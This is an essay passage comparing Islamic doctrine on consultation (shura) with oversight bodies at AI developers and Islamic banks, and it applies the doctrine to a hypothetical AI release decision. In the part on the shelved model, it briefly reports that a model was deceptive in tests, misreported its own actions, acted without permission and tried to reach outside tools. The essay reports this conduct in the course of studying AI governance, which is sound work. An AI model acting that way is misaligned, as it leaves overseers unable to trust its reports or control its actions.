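Al-Raysuni gives a broader general rule that nobody, ruler or otherwise, may dispose of a shared matter without "counsel or permission from those concerned", which leaves it unclear whether asking is enough. He also warns that husbands, fathers, muftis and anyone with political, administrative, academic or social authority will tend to become authoritarian if they can act without consulting. A company director surely has administrative authority, but a warning about what unchecked power does to people doesn't by itself impose a legal duty on directors.

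Private ownership of a company doesn't make the consequences of its decisions private. This is the reply to the objection that companies, as private property, fall under the freedom al-Raysuni gives people to manage their private affairs without consulting anyone. The reply needs a limit, because almost every business affects outsiders somehow, and a duty to consult all of them about everything would be unworkable. Al-Raysuni offers a rough limit when he says that consultation ranges from recommended to obligatory according to how important the issue is and how seriously it affects people. By that standard, releasing a powerful AI system is a much better candidate for a duty to consult than a baker's new recipe.

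The argument for a duty to consult is easier to make within the company. Partners who pool their money own the business together, so it is "their affair" in a plain sense. That gives shareholders a claim to take part in the decision, but it gives no such claim to the people who will live with the product.

Some recent Islamic legal writing treats companies as responsible for AI. In *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption*, Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues conclude that an AI system lacks legal capacity (*ahliyyah*), so responsibility for transactions it makes on its own stays with accountable people or legal entities. A bank therefore can't shift responsibility to its software, but this doesn't imply that the bank must consult anyone before installing it.

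None of this creates a duty that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta would recognise, since none of them professes to follow Islamic norms. For them, shura can only be a standard others use to judge them, like any other theory of how to use power well. A company like Humain is different because the state that owns it cites the verses in its own laws.

### Scholars who supervise banks

Islamic banks already consult religious scholars, and many countries require them to. A Shariah supervisory board is a panel of jurists who decide whether a bank's products comply with Islamic law. For example, a bank that wants to finance house purchases can't charge interest, so its staff might design a contract in which the bank buys the house and resells it to the customer at a higher price, payable in instalments. The scholars then approve the contract, demand changes or reject it. Auditors later check that the bank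 did what the scholars approved, and the bank normally gives any income from forbidden transactions to charity.

Whether the board's rulings bind the management depends on the country. Under the governance standard of AAOIFI, a standard-setting body in Bahrain, a board should have at least three members and its rulings bind the institution. Shareholders appoint the members on the directors' recommendation. The standard has legal force only where a regulator adopts it.

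Malaysia has put the rule into law. Under its Islamic Financial Services Act of 2013, a bank that learns it is acting against its Shariah committee's advice must stop at once, tell the central bank, and within thirty days submit a plan to correct the problem. The maximum penalty is eight years in prison and a fine of 25 million ringgit. The rulings of a national Shariah Advisory Council prevail over those of the banks' committees and also bind the courts. In 2019 Malaysia's highest court upheld the council's power to bind courts by five votes to four. The dissenting judges thought it took judicial power away from judges.

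In 2007, by contrast, Britain's financial regulator wanted Islamic banks to show that their scholars only advised, because scholars who could direct management might count as directors and have to meet the requirements for directors.

These boards show that a company can operate under advisers whom its executives can't overrule. But they differ from the consultation in 3:159 because their main job is to decide what sacred law permits. In this respect, a Shariah board resembles Iran's Guardian Council more than a shura council. It can approve a product that is lawful but a bad investment. Its members are scholars chosen for their learning, so customers and employees have no seat on it.

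Critics mostly object that the bank pays the scholars who judge its products. A bank that dislikes strict scholars can look for lenient ones, a practice known as fatwa shopping. The economist Mahmoud El-Gamal has argued that much of the industry spends its effort repackaging conventional loans as Islamic contracts, and that scholars earn fees for certifying the result. A small number of well-known scholars have also held a large share of the board seats across the industry, which leaves them little time for each bank and makes their agreement less meaningful than it appears.

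The critics' best-known evidence is a 2007 statement by Muhammad Taqi Usmani, who chaired AAOIFI's own Shariah board, that about 85% of the Islamic bonds then on the market in the Gulf did not fully comply with Islamic law. Issuers had promised to buy back the underlying assets at face value, which made the bonds too much like interest-bearing loans. Scholars had approved those bonds, and their approval was binding, but a board's binding power is only useful if the board is willing to reject products. In the scholars' defence, a reputation for approving anything would eventually make their approval worthless, and a scholar exposed the problem. Malaysia addresses part of the problem by limiting how many institutions of the same kind one scholar may advise.

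### Who can stop an AI company?

AI developers have several bodies that look like councils. None of them uses the word shura, so the comparison to shura is an inference. The table lists their formal powers.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can stop | Can management override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | The release of a model | No, but the committee answers to the Foundation's board |
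| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The company | Nothing | Yes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | No particular release, but it elects and can remove directors | No, though a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust |
| Meta's Oversight Board, ruling on a post | Meta helped choose the first members. The board now selects new ones, whom the trustees of its funding appoint | Meta's decision about that post | No, unless the ruling would break the law |
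| Meta's Oversight Board, recommending a policy | The same | Nothing | Yes, but Meta must respond in public |
| Panels of experts | The company | Nothing | Yes |
| Public-input exercises | The organisers recruit participants | Nothing | Yes |

### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's main safety body began as an advisory one and moved towards what the shura debate calls binding consultation. In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that a new Safety and Security Committee would make recommendations to the full board. Chief executive Sam Altman would be one of the committee's leaders, so he was advising the board on decisions about his own work. Four months later, Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had left the committee and that it could now delay a launch until its safety concerns were met.

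The company has since reorganised. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and the committee belongs to the charity's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the reorganisation, notes that the charity alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It adds that the company must consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security, and that the committee can require it to reduce risks. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel with authority to halt the release of systems it finds unsafe.

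On paper, then, executives can't overrule the committee. But Kolter declined in that interview to say whether it had ever stopped or delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee also depends on the people it supervises for information. When it gained its powers in 2024, The Decoder reported that senior management would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. If those briefings are always reassuring, the committee may never use its veto.

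The charity and the company also share a board chair, Bret Taylor. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He joined the committee but has no vote on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wrote this as he joined, so he is probably willing to disagree with the company.

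A second body, the Safety Advisory Group, is made up of OpenAI leaders who recommend what safeguards a model needs. It is advisory in the jurists' sense. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, the leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". The committee oversees these decisions, so it could insist on a recommendation that the leadership had rejected.

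Both bodies rely on staff who find problems and report them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter to the committee, the advisory group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny leaking information to the press and acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. Their account is one side of a dispute and doesn't establish how many employees are afraid. But the complaint matters for any theory of consultation. Al-Raysuni holds that consultation isn't valid unless people are free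 to think and to speak with complete honesty, and that without this freedom it is a ruse. By his test, a company could have a committee with a full veto and still fail if the people who know about the risks keep quiet.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, following the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to reach outside tools when that could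 be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's own bar (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). So although the company gave up its plan after researchers objected, this is not clearly a case of a ruler giving way to his advisers. None of the reports cited here describes the Safety and Security Committee ordering the company to stop, or executives wanting to go ahead and being overruled.

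Advisers bind a company if they can stop it when it disagrees with them. But a company may also shelve a model because its own standard leads it to conclude that it should, so a shelved model alone doesn't show whether advice is binding. The story of Badr doesn't show whether advice is binding either, since nobody in it advised against fighting. To learn whether anyone's advice binds OpenAI, one would need a case in which its executives wanted to release a model and the committee said no.

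A company's own standard can still restrain it. OpenAI cancelled a flagship product shortly before its annual developer conference, which was presumably expensive and embarrassing. It had also adopted what its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so even OpenAI's staff aren't supposed to use a model that fails.

The weakness is that whoever sets a standard can change it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules in August 2026. The changes seem to have made the rules stricter. After an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned training run of one kind. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that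 earlier that month the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyberattack abilities. But OpenAI could also loosen its rules, for example after a competitor's launch. Like al-Qurtubi's ruler, it judges for itself whether it has met its obligation.

Legislation can make a company's own standard harder to abandon. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and allows the state to seek penalties if they don't. This obligation comes from the legislature rather than from advisers. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirement, and the document also serves as a public summary under the European Union's code of practice. The company still writes the framework and may revise it, so the law holds OpenAI to its current promises more than to any particular level of safety.

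### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to influence the company through its board. According to the company's 2023 account, the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some directors, eventually a majority. The trustees own no stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024.

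The trust cannot veto a model's release. If the trustees thought a release reckless, they could press the directors they had elected and, as a last resort, replace them, but the model would probably be released before they could replace anyone. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy also provided that the board would approve changes to the policy "in consultation with" the trust, which required the board to consult the trust but not to follow its view.

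The trustees resemble those who loose and bind, the leading people who chose a ruler, but written rules give the trustees a clearer way to check the people they have chosen. A large enough majority of stockholders can still change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. Investors who agreed among themselves could therefore end the trustees' power over the company. The 2023 account did not give the size of the majority required.

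Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right, since the two companies had different models and safeguards. But each company was judging itself while preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Meta's Oversight Board

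Meta's Oversight Board has the longest public record of any of these bodies. It began work in 2020 and hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. Meta funds the board through a trust and can't simply take the money back. That answers part of the objection to scholars on a bank's payroll, but the trust will eventually need more money.

Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down, unless doing so would break the law. It may refuse the board's policy recommendations, but it must reply to them publicly, normally within sixty days. The board used both powers in a 2023 case from Cambodia. The prime minister, Hun Sen, had threatened his opponents with violence in a video that Meta left up because it thought the speech newsworthy. The board overruled Meta, and Meta took the video down. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, but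 Meta declined.

Meta has acted on most of the board's recommendations, at least in part. By the board's own count in early 2023, it had made 191, and Meta had implemented about two-thirds of them in full or in part or reported progress on them. By the board's fifth anniversary, the total had passed 300 and the share was roughly three-quarters. These counts are generous because they group finished reforms with promising starts and give small changes the same weight as large ones. After the board criticised a programme that gave celebrities and politicians extra protection from moderation, Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the board's 32 recommendations at least in part, but more than half of those only in part.

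Even so, the record is evidence for the middle position between binding and advisory consultation. Advice that a company may refuse can still change what it does, at least when the advice is public and the company has to give a reasoned answer. For example, in 2024 the board decided a case about a misleadingly edited video of President Biden and called Meta's policy on manipulated media incoherent. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated content.

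The arrangement works only when Meta asks or a user appeals. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, probably its most important decisions about speech in years. The board commented only afterwards, complaining that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published no assessment of their effects on human rights. The board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but it has no say over whether Meta builds or releases an AI model.

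### Experts and the public

Companies also appoint panels of outside experts, usually without giving them any power. OpenAI planned an advisory group of security practitioners called the Frontier Risk Council (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*). Google announced an external council on AI ethics in 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later, after employees objected to some of its members.

The clearest case of a company overriding its advisers is Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras. In 2022 its AI ethics board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the chief executive announced a plan to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine of the board's members resigned, and the company paused the project within days. The vote had not bound Axon, but the resignations did it some harm. Advisers without a veto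 can sometimes make themselves harder to ignore by resigning, provided they have other work.

More often it is hard to tell whether advice changed a decision. OpenAI dropped a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT in March 2026. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports that advisers had warned the mode could become a "suicide coach". But OpenAI may have dropped it mainly for other reasons. The same article mentions errors in checking users' ages, worried investors and a change of business strategy, and Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that the company wanted to do long-term research first.

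In November 2026 OpenAI began admitting outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Evaluating a model is different from approving its release, but the arrangement includes rules for publication, and published findings would let other people see when the company had gone ahead against advice.

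All these panels consist of experts. Maududi would require companies to consult the people their decisions affect, and they have done less of this. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI asked a similar number of people in several countries to judge its models' answers, and changed some of its guidelines to match. Both exercises consulted a wider group than any Shariah board does, and both had some effect. But the companies chose the questions, and they asked how a model should behave, not whether to build it or when to release it.

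## What would each view require of a decision to build or release powerful AI?

Islamic bodies and scholars have begun to issue rulings and papers on AI. They mostly discuss which uses of AI are right, and say much less about who should decide whether to build or release a system. The statements considered here contain no position on whether consultation is binding.

### Islamic statements on AI

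The most authoritative statement is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the Academy's jurists passed in Doha that May. They presume that people may develop and use AI, subject to six conditions. Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful. It must bring benefit and prevent harm. It must not insult religions. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation. Its use must be honest, transparent and properly documented.

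The AI resolution does not include consultation among its conditions. Ten years earlier, in Resolution 205, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy had told Muslims that they must observe shura. The AI resolution lists earlier rulings that the jurists reviewed, on moral rights, smart contracts and praying behind an imam heard by telephone, radio or television, but Resolution 205 is not on the list. Its general duty to consult on shared affairs could still be read as covering AI without a special mention. The Academy didn't draw that conclusion, though, and it wouldn't settle whether the advice binds, because Resolution 205 left that open too.

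The Academy also didn't say who should apply the six conditions, and informed people disagree about whether a given system does more good than harm. Rashid Rida, who required rulers to consult even about how to carry out a clear text, would presumably want consultation here. The condition about security leaves less room for consultation, because it makes no exception for a system whose benefits outweigh the threat, and consultation can't permit what the law forbids. Read strictly, it would rule out some releases before anyone voted. But advisers could still disagree about whether the threat was real, which would again raise the question of who decides.

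The jurists in Doha had also reviewed the Riyadh Charter, which the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO) and the Saudi data and AI authority (SDAIA) produced. The two bodies launched it in September 2024, and 53 member countries approved it in March 2025, according to the abstract of ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026).

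The Charter comes closer to shura than the resolution does. ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a paper for a meeting of education ministers, describes participation as one of the Charter's three guiding principles. Under this principle, AI policy should come from broad consultation and not be "dictated by a select few". Participants should include governments, universities, industry, civil society and, "most importantly, the communities affected by AI technologies". This resembles Maududi's view that it is unjust to decide a matter without the people whose interests it involves. But ICESCO presents participation as a way to gain transparency and trust, and doesn't say what should happen when the communities object.

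ICESCO's *At the Global AI Summit* (2024) reports a plan for an advisory AI Monitoring Committee, which would give "strategic recommendations to policymakers" on the advice of qualified experts. ICESCO also says it does not seek to infringe on "academic, industrial, or commercial liberties", so it's hard to read the Charter as giving anyone a veto over a company's release.

ICESCO's own consultation on the Charter was fairly broad among officials and specialists. Experts met in September 2023, people from 23 member states met in Muscat in July 2024, and a workshop for Africa and Latin America followed in Rabat. ICESCO says the general public's views also helped shape the Charter, but it describes the participants at these meetings as officials, academics, experts and people from industry and civil society. The Rabat workshop ended on 30 August and ICESCO's director-general announced the launch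 on 11 September, which left only twelve days to change a text that several institutions had already agreed on.

Scholars writing for themselves have been no more definite. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) argue from trust, harm and benefit in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research institute in North America. They quote the Prophet's saying that everyone is a shepherd responsible for a flock, and apply it to the developers and executives whose tools influence billions of people. For Muslim organisations that use AI in religious settings, they recommend committees of scholars and technical experts to evaluate each tool before use and "review and approve" any updates.

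A committee that must approve an update can presumably refuse it, so this recommendation is close to binding consultation. But it would apply to a mosque or school that adopts a chatbot, not to the company that trained the underlying model. It also lets the committee veto updates but not make the organisation adopt anything.

Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, call for independent oversight bodies of Islamic scholars, ethicists and AI specialists, and for dedicated regulators to provide "oversight and guidance". That phrase could describe a binding or an advisory role, since a company can ignore guidance but can't normally ignore a regulator. Razzaq and Razzaq (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Responsibility*, judge AI by seven Islamic principles, which include justice, trust and public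 welfare but not shura.

The omission may come from the documents these writers drew on. ICESCO names seven international documents that inspired its Charter, and six come from outside the Islamic world, including the 2017 Asilomar principles and the OECD and UNESCO recommendations. Such documents mostly list qualities that AI should have, such as fairness and privacy. A writer who looks for Islamic equivalents will quickly find justice and dignity, but may never consider who makes decisions about AI.

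### Six of nine advisers object

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained an AI system that can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. The chief executive wants to release it next week. Of her nine advisers, six want to hold it back until the safeguards improve, and three think it is ready. The example assumes that the duty to consult applies to companies, that no clear text decides the matter, and that these nine are the right people to consult. No jurist has ruled on a case like this, so applying any jurist's view to it requires inference.

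If consultation is only recommended, as al-Shafi'i held, the chief executive may release the system despite her advisers' objections, and could have done so without consulting anyone. But her other duties still apply. If she accepts the Fiqh Academy's conditions, the system must prevent harm, and six informed objections are evidence that it might not. She doesn't have to follow the advisers' recommendation, but she must consider what they have told her about the system.

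If consultation is obligatory but advisory, she must ask and, on al-Jassas's argument, do so while the answer can still change her mind. She may then side with the three. Al-Qurtubi and Ibn Taymiyyah would add that she must choose the opinion best supported by the Qur'an and the Prophet's example, whoever holds it. The texts will probably give her only general guidance about avoiding harm, so she will have to judge the test results on a safeguard's reliability herself.

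Qahtan al-Duri's rule lets only a mujtahid override the majority. Very few heads of AI companies have that legal training, so the one in this case would have to follow the six and withhold the system.

She might reply that she is an expert in the relevant subject because she trained as a machine-learning researcher. That stretches al-Duri's term a long way, and it would exempt many heads of AI companies from the rule, since many have technical backgrounds. Keeping to his legal meaning is also odd, because a learned mufti who ran the company could override all nine advisers without understanding how the system works. He would lose that freedom only if he had authorised them to decide.

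If the majority's view is binding, she may not release the system, though she can keep arguing that the six are wrong. It's less clear what she must do instead. Suppose three of the six want a two-month delay, two want to release the system only to security firms, and one wants never to release it. All six oppose an immediate release, but no other plan has a majority, so someone has to put a second question to a vote.

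Muhammad Asad's scheme would also let her take the dispute to his tribunal of jurists. If the company adopted the two-thirds majority he suggested for the gravest matters, one adviser's change of mind could alter the result, since six of nine is exactly two-thirds. The result would also depend on whether the company needed two-thirds to release the system or to stop it.

### All nine object

Unanimity changes remarkably little in the formal positions.

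| View | Six of nine object | All nine object |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation is only recommended | She may release | She may release |
| Consultation is obligatory but advisory | She may release after a genuine hearing | She may release after a genuine hearing, but no adviser supports her |
| Al-Duri's rule | She must hold back, unless she is a mujtahid who has not let the advisers decide | The same |
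| The majority binds | She must hold back | She must hold back |

The advisory view is somewhat harder to defend when the advisers are unanimous. Its defenders usually describe a leader who hears conflicting advice and picks the better argument, even if fewer people made it. When all nine advisers object, none of them has made the argument she wants to follow. She may still have a good one, but she can't claim to have found it by consulting. The Prophet's reported promise to Abu Bakr and Umar is also a difficulty for her position, since it describes a leader yielding to advisers who agree with each other. Someone could reasonably hold that only unanimous advice is binding, which would let her release the system over six objections but not over nine.

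The two cases differ much more as evidence. Suppose that each adviser judges such questions correctly 60% of the time and the chief executive 80% of the time, that they all judge independently, and that release and delay were equally likely to be right beforehand. Her own judgement then makes the odds four to one in favour of release. If six advisers object and three support release, the supporters cancel out three of the objectors. Each of the three remaining objections divides the odds by 1.5, because an adviser is one and a half times as likely to be right as wrong. That leaves odds of about 1.2 to one, or a 54% chance that release is right. If all nine object, the chance falls to about 9%.

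So a capable chief executive who overrides six of nine advisers should put the chance that she is wrong at just under half. If both mistakes would be equally bad, releasing is still marginally better. If a wrongful release would do more than about 1.2 times the damage of a needless delay, she should wait. AbuTaleb and colleagues apply to AI the legal maxim that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits. A chief executive who took it seriously would often hold back in such a case even on the advisory view, under which no rule about consultation obliges her to. The maxim doesn't settle every case, because delay can also do harm. For example, a hospital might have used a tool that finds software flaws to repair its systems before someone attacked them.

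These figures depend heavily on the advisers judging independently. If all nine relied on the same faulty test, she would have a better reason to override them, provided she could show them what was wrong with it. But if she can show them that, she should be able to change some of their minds before she decides.

### When the advisers want to go ahead

A chief executive may be more cautious than her advisers, although writers who want to restrain rulers usually imagine the ruler as the reckless one. If six advisers want to release a system and she wants to hold it back, the advisory view allows her to withhold it. Binding consultation in the full sense requires her to carry out the majority's decision, so she would have to release a system she believes is dangerous.

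Supporters of binding consultation could avoid this by letting advisers veto a release but not order one. OpenAI's safety committee has roughly that power. The maxim about preventing harm offers an Islamic argument for treating blocking a release differently from ordering one. But the change gives up part of the case for majority rule. If the affair belongs to the whole group, it isn't obvious why the group may block a release but not order one. A majority might want the system for good reasons, such as speeding up medical research, and a single cautious person would then be overriding them. A veto protects people from harmful releases, but those who prefer it have to accept that more beneficial systems will be withheld.

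The same questions arise earlier, when a company decides whether to build the system. AbuTaleb and colleagues want Islamic judgement to begin at a technology's conception, because they argue that later safeguards can't repair a corrupt purpose or design. Consulting at that stage also has the advantage that the company hasn't yet spent the money to build the system, but nobody knows exactly what the finished system will be able to do. A majority in favour of building therefore shouldn't count as a majority in favour of releasing, and a developer bound by consultation would need to consult at least twice.

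### Who should be asked?

The case assumed that the nine advisers were the right people. Al-Raysuni's three tests are knowledge, integrity and experience. A company's own engineers clearly pass the knowledge test and usually the experience test. Integrity is more difficult, even for honest engineers, because many own shares that may rise if the release goes well, and some will worry about their jobs. A panel made up only of employees will know a great deal but may hesitate to tell the chief executive what she doesn't want to hear.

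Jurists would help with some of the Fiqh Academy's conditions, such as whether a system's purpose and funding are lawful, but they can't replace engineers. AbuTaleb and colleagues hold that scholars can't give meaningful guidance without understanding how AI works and what it does in practice. They cite Ibn al-Qayyim's warning that someone who doesn't understand reality will not understand God's rulings about it. A jurist with no technical training could pass the test of knowledge on interest-bearing loans but fail it on software flaws. A company that doesn't follow Islamic law doesn't particularly need jurists, though it may want to know how Muslim users will judge its product.

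Al-Raysuni's examples from family life in *The Place of Consultation in Islamic Life* suggest that his tests do not exclude the public, even though most people lack technical knowledge. He recommends that parents consult even young children, to accustom them to the practice. He also reports that when A'isha asked the Prophet whether a family should ask a girl's opinion before giving her in marriage, he said they should. Neither the child nor the girl needs to be an expert, and the girl has a claim to be asked because it is her marriage.

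By analogy, people who will live with an AI system have a claim to be asked about it, whether or not they could build one. They also know things the engineers don't. A nurse, for example, knows what happens on a ward when a computer gives a confident wrong answer. But a company can't ask everyone its software might harm the way a family can ask a daughter, so it would need representatives whom those people trust. A panel recruited by the company is a weak version of that.

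People outside the developer's country have an equally good claim if being affected is what matters, and al-Raysuni's general rule about shared matters makes no exception for foreigners. They probably have the least influence at present. AbuTaleb and colleagues note that a handful of mostly American firms dominate the training of large models, while most Muslims live in developing countries. They argue that these models work badly in languages such as Arabic, Urdu, Farsi and Malay, and that companies often send the work of screening disturbing content to poorly protected workers in poorer countries. They want Muslim societies to build their own computing infrastructure and models. That would give those societies decisions of their own to consult about, but it wouldn't give them a say in what an American company releases to the whole world.

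The position of non-Muslims is less settled. Verse 42:38 describes believers, and 3:159 is about the Prophet's own followers, so neither directly covers them. Both reasons for consulting people still support including them, since a Christian engineer may know most about the safeguard and a Hindu hospital patient may suffer most if it fails. Whether they may have a binding vote is a harder question. Al-Mawardi allowed a non-Muslim to serve as a vizier who carries out the caliph's orders, but not as one who holds delegated authority. Someone who followed him might welcome non-Muslim advisers as long as their advice wasn't binding. Namik Kemal, by contrast, expected Greek deputies to sit in an Ottoman assembly that made laws. Kemal's approach is much easier to apply to an AI company, where many engineers, directors and customers will not be Muslims, and where dividing the vote by religion would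 have nothing to do with the quality of the safeguards.

Nine seats can't represent all these groups, and they don't need to. Ibn Khuwayyiz Mindad's old practice of dividing consultation by subject suggests asking engineers how often the safeguard fails and asking the people exposed to it how many failures they would accept. This division works whether consultation is binding or advisory, but it matters much more if consultation is binding, because the company then has to settle in advance which group's vote decides which question.

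### Could an AI system be one of the advisers?

According to a saying of the Prophet, a person asked for advice is a trustee. In al-Tabarani's version, reported from Ali, the adviser must recommend what he would do for himself, and commentators treat failing to do so as a breach of trust. The Emirati cabinet already uses software that it calls an adviser, so it matters whether software could meet this standard.

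Software might well meet the test of knowledge. AbuTaleb and colleagues argue that AI systems can't issue religious rulings, but acknowledge that the largest models solve Olympiad-level problems and detect cancer more accurately than experts. Their objection is about responsibility. A scholar forms an intention, can explain the reasoning behind a ruling, and answers for it to God and the community, but a model's reasoning has no author who could do the same. They reject the reply that human scholars are also, in a sense, programmed by their teachers and culture, but add that their case doesn't depend on rejecting it.

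The same argument applies to the trustee, although the paper doesn't make the connection. Someone who can be trusted with advice can also betray that trust and be blamed for it. If an AI system has no moral agency, as both the paper and Razzaq and Razzaq maintain, it can give wrong advice but can't betray anyone. The adviser's duty to recommend what he would do for himself also makes little sense for a system that has no life for the decision to affect. Anyone who thinks some AI systems have interests or agency will find this less convincing. The Fiqh Academy has left the question open, since it recommended a study of whether the law should grant AI legal personality.

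A company might offer to take responsibility for the system's advice. The company would then be the trustee, and a chief executive who consulted a model trained by her own company would largely be consulting herself, because her staff chose its training and can change it before the next meeting. The problem is worse if she consults the model about whether to release it or a closely related model built from the same data.

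She could still use AI to prepare for consultation. AbuTaleb and colleagues distinguish between issuing a ruling and transmitting one, which even a child can do by reading aloud from a book. They allow AI to help scholars search texts and collect precedents, provided that people do the reasoning. Similarly, a human adviser could use a model to check the test results, then present the conclusion as her own and answer for it. Under advisory consultation, giving the model a seat as well would do limited damage, because the chief executive could discount its advice. Under binding consultation, its vote might decide the matter five to four, and nobody would be accountable for that vote.

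### Urgency and rivals

The most common practical objection to consultation is that there isn't time. That would be a problem for both views, but asking nine people about a release takes days, while training a large model takes months. An emergency more often calls for switching a system off than for releasing one, so a sensible rule would let the chief executive withdraw a dangerous system at once and consult afterwards, but require her to consult before a launch.

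Competition is a more serious objection, mainly to binding consultation. Suppose a competitor with worse safeguards will release a similar system next month. If six advisers stop the more careful company from releasing its own, customers may move to the less careful one, and the delay may protect nobody. Under an advisory rule, the chief executive can take that risk into account and overrule the advisers.

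The advisers can take competition into account too. If the chief executive can't persuade five of nine informed people that a rival changes the answer, perhaps it doesn't. The rival can also make the same argument about her company, and then both companies release systems that their advisers think unsafe. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that competition discourages restraint, and cite what they call Anthropic's "retreat from unilateral safety constraints". They also compare AI with social media, where in their view Muslim scholars responded only after harmful habits had formed. Restraint by one company may still achieve little, but a chief executive who can set advice aside whenever a rival appears will nearly always have an excuse. A binding rule that applied to every competitor would remove most of the problem, but no company's advisers can create one.

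### Secrecy

A developer may not want to tell outsiders about a system that writes attack programs, because the details could help criminals or competitors. This is an objection to consulting widely, whether the result is binding or advisory, but it has little force against consulting a small group under a duty of confidence. The saying about the trustee fits that duty, since someone who is told a secret in order to give advice is a trustee of the secret too. The public can also answer some questions without the details, such as whether they would accept a higher risk of power cuts in return for better software.

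Secrecy weakens advisory consultation more than binding consultation. A binding vote against release stops it even if nobody outside hears about the vote, but a chief executive who may ignore the vote is restrained mainly by the chance that others will learn she did. Keeping the advice secret removes that restraint. The middle position, which lets her override her advisers but requires her to publish her reasons, would therefore need a way to publish something useful without the dangerous details. She could at least disclose that six of nine advisers objected.

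### Expertise

Some people think these decisions are too technical for anyone but specialists. This objection is strongest against a binding vote by a mixed group, because five people who don't understand the test results could outvote four who do. Under advisory consultation, the chief executive can give more weight to those four. This helps only if she can tell who understands the results, and a chief executive who came from sales or finance might not be able to.

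Kannike and Fahm illustrate a problem with leaving such matters entirely to specialists. In their example, a hospital in a predominantly Muslim country uses AI to help with diagnosis, but doctors and patients can't tell how the system reaches its conclusions, and it is hard to establish who is responsible when one is wrong. They propose an independent body that includes scholars, ethicists and AI specialists, but they don't include the doctors and patients among its members.

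The objection also depends on the disagreement being technical. If the six advisers think the safeguard will fail once in a thousand attempts and the three think once in ten thousand, specialists should settle it. But if all nine accept the one-in-a-thousand figure and disagree about whether that risk is acceptable, specialists have no more authority than anyone else on the question.

### Who answers for the decision?

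Binding consultation separates the person who signs the decision from the people who make it. The Prophet said that the shepherd answers for the flock, but it seems unfair to hold a chief executive responsible for a system she released only because a majority forced her to. AbuTaleb and colleagues explain that under the law of liability, someone who directly causes harm is liable even if the act was not forbidden in itself, while someone who causes it indirectly is liable only if their own act was impermissible. They place liability for AI on the people who program, deploy or use it, and do not include advisers. The members of a majority that ordered a release might therefore owe nothing to the people the system harmed.

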